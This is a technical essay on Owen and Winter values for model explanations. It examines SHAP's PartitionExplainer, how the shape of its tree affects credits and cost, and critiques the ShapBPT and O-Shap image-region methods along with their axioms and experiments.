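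*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) groups the pixels of an image when a second derivative of the model's output shows a strong interaction between them. It sets a maximum group size and uses the outlines of objects to guide the merging. This keeps the groups readable, but pixels in different groups can still interact, so Owen values can differ from Shapley values.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, avoid the search by using neural networks that are sums of smaller networks, each with a known set of inputs. Merging overlapping sets gives groups that don't interact with each other, so no test or threshold is needed. They use these groups to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction when the other features vary within a given range. In general, this can require an exponential number of checks, even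 if each small network has only a few inputs. If the merged groups are also small, the number of rounds of checking grows only linearly with the size of the model.

On nine data sets, Refaeli and colleagues compared models that include every pair of features, which connects all the features into one group, with models restricted to small separate groups. The restricted models were more accurate on three data sets, equally accurate on four, and at most about one percentage point less accurate on the other two. A developer can therefore sometimes fix the groups before training and build the model around them. Under the marginal function, the Owen value for these groups still equals the Shapley value, because the model has no interactions between features in different groups.

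## The SHAP library's partition explainer and groups nested in a tree

So far, every coalition structure has had a single level of unions, with no smaller groups inside them. Some data need nested groups, for instance when a union contains both a feature and its copy. The easiest way to compute Owen values, the PartitionExplainer tool in the open-source SHAP library, also uses nested groups.

### Winter's value for nested groups

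According to Besner's *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* (2018), Owen suggested in 1977 that a union might contain closer-knit groups, such as a clan that acts together against the union's other members. Winter turned this suggestion into a rule in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989). The rule starts from a series of coalition structures, each subdividing the unions of the one above. It divides the total among the largest groups, then each group's share among the groups inside it, and so on down to single players. It gives the Owen value when there is one level of unions and the Shapley value when there are none.

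As with the Owen value, averaging over arrival orders gives the same result. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024), a paper on valuing the training data of graph models, allows only orders in which the members of each group, at every level, arrive consecutively.

With nested groups, an interaction still splits equally at each level among the groups that contain at least one of its members. In the earlier example with unions {1, 3} and {2}, adding a copy of feature 1 lowered feature 3's credit from 1/4 to 1/6. If feature 1 and its copy form a smaller group inside their union, they get 1/8 each and feature 3 keeps its 1/4.

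The axioms need little change. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya show that only Winter's value satisfies efficiency, marginality and two symmetry axioms, once symmetry between unions applies to groups that share the same larger groups at every higher level. Besner cites a shorter list by Calvo, Lasaga and Winter, containing only efficiency and a balance condition. Under this condition, if either of two groups inside the same larger group leaves, the other's total must change by the same amount in both cases.

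A survey, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), stated that games with nested groups had not yet received attention in machine learning. PartitionExplainer, which dates from 2020, was already computing values for these games under the name "Owen values".

### Splitting credit down a binary tree

PartitionExplainer uses a partition tree whose root contains all the features. Each group of more than one feature splits into exactly two smaller groups, and the leaves are single features.

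Suppose a node has children L and R, and Q is the set of outside features already present. Either child can arrive first, so L's credit is the average of what it adds before R and what it adds after R:

½[v(Q ∪ L) − v(Q)] + ½[v(Q ∪ L ∪ R) − v(Q ∪ R)]

R's credit has the same form, and the two add up to v(Q ∪ L ∪ R) − v(Q), the total to divide at that node. If L has children, the explainer divides L's contribution between them twice, once with Q present and once with Q ∪ R present, and averages the results. The process starts at the root with Q empty.

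Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion. For a feature i in L, its credit inside a node A is

Ωᵢ(Q, A) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, L) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ R, L),

and at the leaf it is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q). They derive the formula from Owen's, since they had not found it in the published literature.

For feature 1 of the model 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3, the tree ((1, 2), 3) gives the same four marginal contributions as Owen's formula with unions {1, 2} and {3}, and therefore the same credit of 4.5.

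### The cost of balanced trees and chains

Each step down the tree doubles the number of contexts, so a leaf at depth d has 2^d marginal contributions to average. In a balanced tree over n features, every leaf has depth log₂ n and therefore needs n marginal contributions, which makes n² in all. Many of them use the same coalitions. When n is a power of two, the whole calculation needs the worths of

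2 + 2(n² − 1)/3

different coalitions.

The other extreme is a chain such as (((1, 2), 3), 4), where features join the group one at a time. Computing the value of the last feature to join takes only two marginal contributions. The first two features, which are deepest in the tree, take 2^(n − 1) each, as many as for the Shapley value, and computing the values of all the features uses every coalition.

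| Features | Coalitions for a balanced tree | Coalitions for a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |

SHAP's documentation accordingly claims quadratic runtime only for balanced trees. Clustering algorithms don't guarantee a balanced tree. If a large group keeps absorbing single features, the tree ends up close to a chain.

A quadratic number of model runs is still large for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) compares PartitionExplainer with its own method, h-Shap, whose number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Users can set the smallest region h-Shap examines and the minimum relevance of a region.

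### How the tree's shape changes the credits

The product X1X2X3X4, explained at all ones against a baseline of zeros, has a single interaction worth 1. The grouping determines how much of it each of the four features receives.

| Structure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, no groups | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Owen, {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
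| Balanced tree ((1, 2), (3, 4)) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chain (((1, 2), 3), 4) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Feature 4 gets four times as much as feature 1 in the chain, although the two play the same role in the model. At each node of a binary tree where both children contain members of an interaction, each child gets half of the interaction's worth that reaches the node. In the chain, feature 1 is below three such nodes and feature 4 is below one.

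Every tree separates two interacting features at exactly one node, so each feature always gets half of their interaction. The two-feature corollary for the Owen value therefore holds for trees too. As SHAP's documentation states, PartitionExplainer returns ordinary Shapley values for linear models. It also does so for any model whose v has no interactions among three or more features.

With three interacting features, a binary tree must first separate one from the other two. That feature gets 1/2 of the interaction and the others get 1/4 each, so no binary tree gives them 1/3 each, even if the features are unrelated. This is a drawback compared with Owen's original rule, which lets an analyst leave unrelated features ungrouped. A clustering algorithm always returns a tree, so if the three features of X1X2X3 are independent, chance correlations in the sample determine which feature gets twice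 the credit of the others.

A group of three related features has the same problem. In the first fraud rule, the three login signals form one union, but a binary tree must pair two of them before adding the third. The table assumes the login signals stay together under one node.

| Login signals paired first | Location mismatch | Foreign IP | VPN use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign IP and VPN use | 16 | 9 | 9 |
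| Location mismatch and foreign IP | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Location mismatch and VPN use | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| None (Owen value) | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The credits from the three trees average to the Owen value. Foreign IP and VPN use play the same role in the rule, but they get equal credit in only one of the trees.

SHAP now has a second tool, CoalitionExplainer, that accepts groups with any number of parts. *Simple California Demo 2.0*, the SHAP notebook that introduces it, calls the credits for nested groups Winter values. Splitting credit among a group's K parts takes on the order of 2^K coalitions in each context, so the tool is practical only when groups have few parts. In the notebook's test on a model of California house prices, CoalitionExplainer reproduces the ordinary Shapley values when given no groups, and PartitionExplainer's credits when given PartitionExplainer's binary tree.

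Computing exact Shapley values for 99 predictions from eight features took 10.1 seconds, while PartitionExplainer took 2.1 seconds with a partition tree built in advance. SHAP's specialised method for tree ensembles took 0.35 seconds, so speed is a weak reason to use a partition tree with these models.

The notebook describes the binary tree's credits as a good estimate of the Shapley values. It suggests this is because the calculation includes each feature's effect when all the others are absent and when all are present, and these two effects bound the feature's credit. The two effects do not bound the credit in general. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features equal 1, each feature adds 0 in both situations but has a Shapley value of 1/3. The tree ((1, 2), 3) gives credits of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Where the tree's credits are close to the Shapley values, a likelier reason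 is that the model's interactions among three or more features are small.

### The credit of a correlated group

SHAP's documentation also states that PartitionExplainer always gives a group of correlated features the credit it "would have had if treated as a group". This needs a qualification, because the group's credit also depends on the rest of the tree. In the product of four features, features 1 and 2 form a group in both trees, but together they get 1/2 in the balanced tree and 1/4 in the chain. As a single player alongside features 3 and 4, they would get 1/3.

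A group's total does not depend on how the tree divides the group, as long as the rest of the tree stays the same. This is because Winter's value has what Besner calls the level game property, a nested version of the quotient game property. For example, if a single leaf replaces the group {1, 2} in the chain, that leaf gets 1/4, the same as the two features together. The total does depend on how the tree arranges the features outside the group.

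The documentation also says that a group's total does not depend on how the model behaves when the explainer breaks up the group's correlated values. This part is correct if the explainer has enough model runs to finish the calculation, because the total uses only coalitions that contain all of the group or none of it. For tables, however, SHAP uses a marginal value function, so the split of credit within the group can be as unstable as in the models that Miroshnikov and colleagues trained.

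The guarantee also covers only groups that are nodes of the tree. In the chain, features 2 and 3 do not form a node, so if they are the correlated pair, their total depends on coalitions that separate them.

### Where the tree comes from

For a table, SHAP clusters the columns by correlation unless the user chooses another measure of distance or supplies a tree. The standard correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation. Two columns with r = −0.9 are 1.9 apart, farther than two unrelated columns, even though each predicts the other well. Latitude and longitude can have this problem in California because the state runs from north-west to south-east. An analyst who wants such columns in one group can use 1 − |r| instead.

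For text, SHAP builds a new tree for every string. The features are tokens (words or parts of words), and the clustering merges neighbouring tokens into phrases. The Chinese-language debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* show the tree for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." SHAP first joins "what" with "a" and "great" with "movie", then joins these pairs, and joins the two halves of the sentence only near the top.

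For images, SHAP builds the tree by repeatedly cutting the picture into rectangles, halving the longer side each time. The tree therefore depends only on the image's dimensions, unlike the tree for a text, which reflects something about the text's content.

Users who want their own tree can supply it through the clustering option of the masker, the object that fills in absent features. The documentation lists a partition_tree argument for PartitionExplainer, but in SHAP's *_partition.py*, an older copy of the explainer's code, the lines that would read it are disabled and the explainer takes its tree from the masker. The current documentation also omits the argument from the function signature. The California notebook passes two custom groupings through partition_tree, so the results it labels as non-binary probably come from the default binary tree.

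### Which data use the explainer by default

SHAP can choose an algorithm automatically. In SHAP's *_explainer.py* (also an older copy), it first looks for a method made for the type of model, such as a linear model or a tree ensemble. If it finds none, it uses PartitionExplainer for text and images, and for tables it calculates credits exactly with up to 10 features, or up to 32 if the masker includes a tree. With more features, it samples arrival orders. The limit is 32 whatever the tree's shape, although a balanced tree of that size needs 684 coalitions and a chain needs billions.

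A data scientist thus gets Shapley values without groups when passing SHAP an ordinary table, but nested Owen values when passing it a sentence, perhaps without realising it. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, tables are treated differently because PartitionExplainer often leaves credit on groups that it has not finished splitting. Sharing credit across a phrase or a patch of an image can make sense, but it may not for clustered columns. The exact and sampling methods can also follow a tree, and they always assign credit to single features. With unlimited model runs, all three methods give the same answer for the same tree.

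### Unfinished groups

The default budget in the older code is 500 coalitions per prediction. That is enough for any tree with eight features and for a balanced tree with 16, but not for a balanced tree with 32. At each step, the explainer splits the waiting node with the largest expected effect, calculated as the node's change to the output multiplied by its weight in the average. When the budget runs out, the program divides each remaining node's credit equally among the features below it.

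The model scores how positive the movie sentence is, in log-odds. The second half, "if you have no taste" with its full stop, raises the score by 0.33 when the first half is present and lowers it by 2.34 when the first half is hidden. Its credit is the average, about −1.00. The explainer did not split this half further, so its six tokens get −0.17 each, and "taste" gets the same credit as "if" or the full stop. "Great" and "movie" likewise get 3.89 each. A reader could easily mistake these equal values for a finding about the words.

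Equal sharing can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In the model X1X3 with the tree ((1, 2), 3), the node {1, 2} gets 1/2. If the explainer stops there, feature 2 gets 1/4, the same as under Kamijo's two-step value. The credits still add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so checking their sum won't reveal that the calculation is incomplete.

The explainer can waste part of its budget. The tokenizer adds a marker at each end of the movie sentence, and the tree splits them off first. Hiding the markers changes nothing, but each one doubles the number of contexts below it, so the model runs on identical inputs four times, according to the debugging notes. Splitting the whole tree takes 494 evaluations, while a tree without the markers would need 122.

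A faster setting, fixed_context, considers each child in only one context. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to the number of features, but the explainer shares each node's interaction equally among all the features below it. For X1X2X3 with the tree ((1, 2), 3), setting fixed_context to 0 gives each feature 1/3, and setting it to 1 gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The full calculation gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

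### BBVA's house-price example

*Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* (2024), from the Spanish bank BBVA's data science unit, BBVA AI Factory, uses public data on 20,640 California districts to predict the logarithm of the median house value. The team replaced latitude and longitude with a measure of spatial density, which left seven features. The model combines two decision trees, of depths 3 and 7, through a linear regression. Its mean squared error is 0.1249, compared with 0.1626 and 0.1259 for the trees alone.

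The team clustered the features by 1 − |r|, which puts the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms close together, and passed the tree to PartitionExplainer through the masker. They compared its credits for 500 test records with those from KernelExplainer, SHAP's general method for estimating ordinary Shapley values. In one record, the credit of median income differs significantly between the two methods. The article shows the credits in a chart but doesn't give their numerical values.

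BBVA AI Factory attributes the difference to grouping, but the two methods also used different background data. KernelExplainer used 2,520 rows to fill in absent features. PartitionExplainer's masker uses at most 100 unless the user raises the limit, and the published code does not raise it. A different background changes v, including the baseline, so some of the difference could remain even without groups. Running both methods on the same rows would have isolated the effect of the tree. This would have taken little computation, since seven features form only 128 coalitions and neither method has to leave any out.

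The article also recommends Owen values because KernelExplainer treats features as independent. PartitionExplainer fills in absent features from background rows, as KernelExplainer does, so the recommendation holds for a correlated group's total credit but not for the split between features within it, such as rooms and bedrooms.

Rashid and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the tree on images. They kept the recursion and a budget of 1,000 evaluations but replaced SHAP's tree of rectangles with one built from the image's content. When 20 people ranked four kinds of explanation by helpfulness, they put the one from the content-based tree first in 51% of cases and the one from SHAP's tree first in 6%.

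## Image regions as groups in ShapBPT and O-Shap

Pixels can't be grouped by meaning, as late-payment counts can, because a single pixel has no meaning. There are also too many to treat separately, since a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176. After five full rounds of halving, which take 682 model runs, SHAP's PartitionExplainer has divided such a picture into only 32 rectangles of 28 × 56 pixels. A limit of 1,000 runs allows little more, unless the explainer leaves some rectangles whole and cuts others more finely. Most pixels therefore share credit with the rest of a large block, whose edges seldom match the edges of anything in the picture.

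Two recent methods keep the Owen value for nested groups but replace the rectangles. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, merges neighbouring regions of similar colour. O-Shap, by Zhou, Xiao and Weng, looks for edges in the image, then merges the areas between them when the model gives them similar scores (*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, 2026).

### How ShapBPT builds its tree

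ShapBPT uses a binary partition tree, which it builds from the bottom up. *Binary Partition Tree Construction from Multiple Features for Image Segmentation* (Randrianasoa, Kurtz and colleagues) describes this kind of tree as a classical way to model an image at different scales.

1. Treat every pixel as a region.
2. Calculate a distance between each pair of neighbouring regions.
3. Merge the closest pair and recalculate the distances to its neighbours.
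4. Repeat until one region covers the whole picture. Each merge becomes a node of the tree.

The distance is

C × A × √P,

where all three quantities describe the region that the pair would form. A is its area in pixels and P is the length of its outline. C measures how much its colour varies. For each of the red, green and blue channels, the program squares the difference between the highest and lowest values, and C is the sum of the three squares.

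The area term delays merges between large regions, which helps keep the tree balanced. It can also outweigh colour. If each channel runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives a distance of 14.7 between a black pixel and a white one next to it. It gives 19.0 between two plain 5 × 10 rectangles that form a square and differ by only 0.1 in each channel, so the black and white pixels would merge first. Colour still matters a great deal overall, since dropping it from the formula in a test on 100 pictures lowered the best overlap between the explanation and the object by 24%, compared with 4% for dropping the outline term.

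The merging uses only the picture, so the tree is fixed before anyone runs the model, as Owen's theory assumes. Like PartitionExplainer, the program then works from the top down and shares the credit of any unsplit region equally among its pixels. It splits the regions with the most credit first. (The paper's main text gives this rule. The pseudocode in its appendix chooses regions by their weight in the average alone, which would split the tree level by level.)

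Rashid and colleagues wanted regions that the explainer could keep splitting. LIME, an older method, switches image segments on and off and fits a linear model to the results. It divides the image only once, so it cannot correct a poor division later. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, gives better segments than LIME's usual ones, but its masks overlap and are not nested, so they do not form a coalition structure.

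### Finding an outline with fewer model runs

Suppose an 8 × 8 pixel picture is blue except for a 4 × 4 red square in the middle, and a model outputs the share of the red pixels that are visible. Each red pixel should get a credit of 1/16 and each blue pixel 0. In the colour tree, neighbouring pixels of the same colour have distance 0, so they merge first, and the last merge joins the red square to the blue area around it. The explainer undoes this merge first, so its credits are exact after two model runs.

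With rectangles, the first two rounds of cuts produce pieces that are all equally red, so every pixel still has the same credit. The pieces match the square only after four rounds, which take 106 runs even if the explainer never cuts up a blue rectangle.

This model has no interactions, so both trees end at the ordinary Shapley values, and the colour tree only reaches them sooner.

In one experiment of the same form, Rashid and colleagues replaced the classifier with a formula that returns the visible share of an object's pixels. They applied it to 574 photographs, each with a mask marking the object. ShapBPT scored better than the rectangles at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. When they varied the budget from 100 to 2,000, the rectangles needed far more runs for similar results. This is the paper's clearest finding, since the right answer is known. It supports using the colour tree to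 reduce error when stopping early, but it cannot show that the regions make better unions, because every tree would eventually give the same answer.

An experiment on damaged hazelnuts probably works similarly. A network trained on undamaged nuts reconstructs each photograph, and v measures the squared reconstruction error. If this error is a sum over the visible pixels, as the description suggests, the exact credits would reproduce the map of errors, including its noise. Rashid and colleagues want to separate the damage from the noise. Averaging over unsplit regions helps, but the noise would return with a large enough budget.

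### What the image scores reward

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven combinations of pictures and models.

| Pictures | Number | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50, everyday objects | 574 | ResNet50, a convolutional network |
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | Formula for the visible share of the object |
| ImageNet-S50 | 621 | SwinViT, a vision transformer |
| ImageNet-S50 | 593 | ViT-Base 16, a vision transformer |
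| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 274 | YOLO11s, an object detector |
| CelebA, faces | 400 | Network that detects brown hair and glasses |
| MVTec, hazelnuts | 280 | Reconstruction network |

(The appendix also gives the number of faces as 106 and as 436.) ShapBPT was compared with SHAP's rectangles and LIME, each at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and with five methods that use a network's internal signals. The best known of these, Grad-CAM, produces a blurred heat map.

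Two of their four scores measure the model's response. AUC⁺ starts from a blank picture, reveals the pixels in order of credit, and averages the model's output along the way, so higher is better. AUC⁻ starts from the full picture and hides the pixels in the same order, so lower is better. Both scores depend only on the ranking of the pixels, not on the size of their credits.

The other two scores measure overlap with the object's mask. For a set of the most highly credited pixels, the intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the set and the mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. Max-IoU is the highest IoU at any cutoff, and AU-IoU is the average over all cutoffs. An explanation that credits every object pixel above every other pixel still scores below 1 on AU-IoU, because most cutoffs include too few or too many pixels. For an object that fills a quarter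 of the picture, the highest possible AU-IoU is 0.47.

Overlap is a good standard only if the model uses the whole object. Suppose a second model uses only the four pixels in one corner of the red square. The table compares an explanation that credits those four pixels equally with one that spreads the credit over all 16 red pixels, with ties in the ranking broken at random.

| Explanation | Max-IoU | AUC⁺ | AUC⁻ |
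|---|---|---|---|
| The corner that the model uses | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The whole red square | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The second explanation credits 12 pixels that the model ignores, yet its overlap is perfect. The response scores correctly rank it below the first. A tree that follows outlines will tend to produce the second explanation if it stops early, and will get a high overlap score as a result.

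Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on part of an object or on something else in the picture. They argue that this should not bias the overlap scores, since every method is scored against the same masks. But those masks can still favour a method whose regions follow outlines. In their package's documentation, they write that the method relies on visible image features to mark out the regions that matter, and that where the features don't do this, the explainer can keep splitting a region down to single pixels. On a full-size photograph, it would rarely have the budget to do so.

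### ShapBPT's results

The paper plots the scores but does not list their values. ShapBPT scores better than the rectangles and the other methods on average over the experiments, and 100 runs are enough to put it ahead of most of them. Statistical tests reject the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average score, but this does not show that ShapBPT beats any particular method.

On ResNet50, ShapBPT's advantage is clearest in the overlap scores, where only Grad-CAM comes close. On the response scores, the rectangles do slightly better than ShapBPT on AUC⁺ and worse on AUC⁻. On SwinViT, ShapBPT leads on all four scores. This is better evidence that its regions suit the model, because the two response scores do not use the masks. Some doubt remains, since computing the response scores means running the network on partly greyed-out pictures. An object cut out along its outline may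 be easier to recognise than the same object in blocks, whichever parts of it the network normally uses.

The user study from the previous section also included LIME and Grad-CAM. Its participants were graduate students with a background in machine learning but no deep knowledge of explanation methods. They ranked explanations for four pictures, showing a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench.

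| Method | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value against ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

Only the difference from the rectangles is significant at the 5% level. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary. They report that participants liked ShapBPT's crisp pictures with little noise. Clarity is an advantage in an explanation, but the participants could not check which pixels the network had used.

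### How O-Shap builds its groups

O-Shap finds its smallest regions with Canny edge detection, a standard image-processing method, and then uses the model to merge them.

1. Blur the picture slightly and measure how sharply it changes at each pixel.
2. Thin the edges to narrow lines. Keep pixels above the 90th percentile of sharpness, along with those above the 75th percentile that connect to them.
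3. Thicken the lines to close gaps. Each enclosed area becomes a segment.
4. Show the model one segment at a time, with the rest of the picture set to a mean value, and record its score.
5. Merge neighbouring segments with similar scores to form the next level. Repeat until one region remains, usually after four or five levels.
6. Compute Owen values through all the levels, down to single pixels.

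The merging step makes the groups depend on the model as well as the picture, so they may not match the objects in it. For example, if a dog's face alone scores 0.9 for "dog" while its body and the grass each score 0.1, the body joins the grass before it joins the face.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that if every group has between two and ten parts, the computation grows between the square and the cube of the number of pixels. This is no improvement on SHAP's balanced tree, which is already quadratic. The condition is also unrealistic for segments bounded by edges, which can contain hundreds of pixels. For a segment of only 50 pixels, the Owen formula needs at least 2⁴⁹ terms per pixel. The published algorithm applies the full formula to every pixel, but O-Shap takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, so the program probably keeps such segments whole or approximates how credit is split among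 their pixels.

### The T-property

Zhou and colleagues argue that a tree of regions should have the positive T-property, a consistency condition from research on image segmentation. If the model assigns a region to a category, it must assign every larger region containing it to the same category. A tree fails if, for example, the model classifies a dog's face as a dog but not the next larger region, which adds some background. They correctly point out that rectangles do not guarantee the property, and offer a proof that their merging rule does.

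The proof assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores, so two high-scoring segments would form a high-scoring region. A neural network need not behave this way. In a picture of a bicycle, for example, each wheel alone might look like a unicycle. The rule favours merging the wheels because their unicycle scores are similar, but the score could drop sharply once both are visible.

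No merging rule can prevent this, because every tree ends in the whole picture. If the model detects something in a segment alone that it does not detect in the whole picture, the condition must fail somewhere above that segment. Zhou and colleagues also call the property necessary for a valid hierarchy, but they do not prove that it makes credits more accurate. The Owen value's own properties hold for any tree.

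### Do O-Shap's axioms lead to the Owen value?

Zhou and colleagues justify the Owen value by four axioms. They keep efficiency and linearity (the additivity axiom) and replace the other two.

- Group symmetry: two members of a union get the same credit if they add the same amount to every coalition inside that union.
- Group dummy: if a union adds nothing to any set of other unions, each of its members gets zero.

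They state that only the Owen value satisfies all four axioms, and cite Owen for the proof. But Owen's axioms are different. His null player axiom applies to single players, and he compares members of a union in every coalition, including those with players from outside the union. He also requires symmetry between unions.

The Owen value does not satisfy the new axioms. Consider the model X1 − X2 + X3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and unions {1, 2} and {3}. Whether or not feature 3 is present, feature 1 alone adds 1, feature 2 alone adds −1, and the two together add 0. Group dummy therefore requires both credits to be 0, but the Owen value gives +1 and −1. The Owen value also violates group symmetry. In the model X1X3, neither feature 1 nor feature 2 adds anything inside their union, but the Owen value gives them unequal credits of 1/2 and 0.

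A different rule also satisfies all four axioms. It calculates each union's Shapley value in the quotient game and splits it equally among the union's members. The credits add up to v(N), and they are linear because the Shapley value is. Members of the same union always get equal credit, and members of a union that adds nothing get zero credit. In the model X1 − X2 + X3, this rule gives X1, X2 and X3 credits of 0, 0 and 1.

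The axioms in fact force equal sharing within every union. Suppose the model is X1, and features 1 and 2 form a union. We can write the model as

X1 = X1X2 + (X1 − X1X2).

In the bracketed part, the union as a whole adds nothing, so both members get 0. In X1X2 they are interchangeable, so they get 1/2 each. By linearity, feature 2 must get 1/2 in a model that ignores it. The same argument covers every interaction. If an interaction already includes a member of a union, extending it to include all the members doesn't change what the union as a whole adds, so each member's credit stays the same. The extension makes the members interchangeable, so their credits must be equal.

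The axioms do not determine the unions' totals, because none requires equal treatment of unions. For example, a rule could always add {1, 2} before {3} and split each union's contribution equally among its members. This rule would satisfy all four axioms and give features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 0, 0 and 1 in X1X2X3.

Zhou and colleagues' objection to the original null player axiom is also mistaken. They argue that each pixel in a region may be redundant while the region as a whole matters, so the axiom would wrongly give every pixel zero. But a null player adds nothing to any coalition, so a pixel that is redundant only when its neighbours are visible is not a null player. If every pixel in a region were null, we could reveal them one at a time without changing the output, so the region would not matter either.

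O-Shap as a whole also breaks linearity, because its groups depend on the model. Consider an example with three segments in a row, where O-Shap merges the most similar neighbours first.

| Model | Scores of single segments | Merged first | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3 + 4X1X2X3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2X1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2, 0, 1 | 2 and 3 | 4, 1, 2 |

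Linearity would require credits of 3, 1 and 3 in the last row. ShapBPT avoids this problem, at least when the calculation finishes, because its tree depends only on the image.

These errors defeat Zhou and colleagues' argument for preferring the Owen value to other rules on images. A reader who accepts their four axioms should instead colour each region evenly, as if it were a composite player. The errors do not affect the formula for nested groups or the Owen value, which Owen's five axioms still characterise. O-Shap's test scores also do not depend on their four axioms.

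### O-Shap's experiments

Zhou and colleagues used five image data sets and one tabular set of census data. They fine-tuned a ResNet on each data set to more than 85% accuracy but report numerical quality scores only for ImageNet-S50, with a ResNet50 classifier. The table shows O-Shap and the two methods that came closest to it. Four other methods scored below O-Shap on every measure.

| Score | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
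|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Mean IoU | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |

The pointing game measures how much of the credit falls on the object, and the bounding-box score measures how well the pixels with the most credit fit inside a box drawn around the object. Mean IoU again measures overlap with the mask. O-Shap leads substantially on mean IoU but by only 0.003 in the pointing game, and its bounding-box score is much worse than SHAP's. The paper does not define F1 or AUC, but they probably measure how well the credits separate object pixels from background. If so, an AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

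At least the first three scores, and probably all five, reward explanations for marking the object. Zhou and colleagues also describe a score based on how the prediction changes when pixels are altered, but their table of results omits it, so they give no numerical evidence that the highlighted pixels affect the model's prediction more.

The table also omits the comparison most relevant to their argument. They tried the Owen value with SHAP's rectangles and with SLIC, a method that groups pixels by colour and position, but show these results only as sample heat maps. The advantage over SHAP in the table could come from the edges, the merging rule, or just the use of groups.

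On the same pictures, O-Shap takes 2.52 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.65 for SHAP and 0.48 for h-Shap. With the much larger ResNet101, O-Shap takes 2.55 seconds, so most of its time probably goes to work other than running the network. When the picture grows from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, SHAP's time rises from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, and O-Shap's rises by a larger factor, from 0.62 to 3.19. Zhou and colleagues describe SHAP's running time as exponential in the number of pixels, but the measured time grows much more slowly than that, so the SHAP program they timed must be an approximation.

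For the census data, which cover 48,842 people and 14 features, Zhou and colleagues compare the correlations between features with the correlations between their credits. They find a closer match for O-Shap than for SHAP and take this as a sign that O-Shap is more accurate. But a model can use one of two correlated features and ignore the other, and an accurate explanation should then not give them matching credits. Zhou and colleagues also do not explain how O-Shap groups the columns of a table, which has no edges to detect.

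### Testing whether the groups suit the model

O-Shap's results therefore show that its explanations are tidier and mark objects more closely, but not whether they are more accurate. The evidence for ShapBPT is stronger: it finds the right pixels sooner when the model uses the whole object, and its response scores on SwinViT suggest that its regions also suit some trained networks. Neither paper separates the effect of different unions from the effect of stopping early.

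A better test would use a model known to rely on evidence that does not follow the object's outline. A researcher could train a classifier on photographs in which a small watermark determines the label, then check how much credit each tree gives the watermark with the same number of model evaluations. To isolate the effect of the unions, the researcher could divide each picture into 16 small squares and arrange them in different balanced trees. Completing the calculation for one tree would take only 172 coalitions. Any difference between the completed results would come from how the trees divide interactions among three or more squares.
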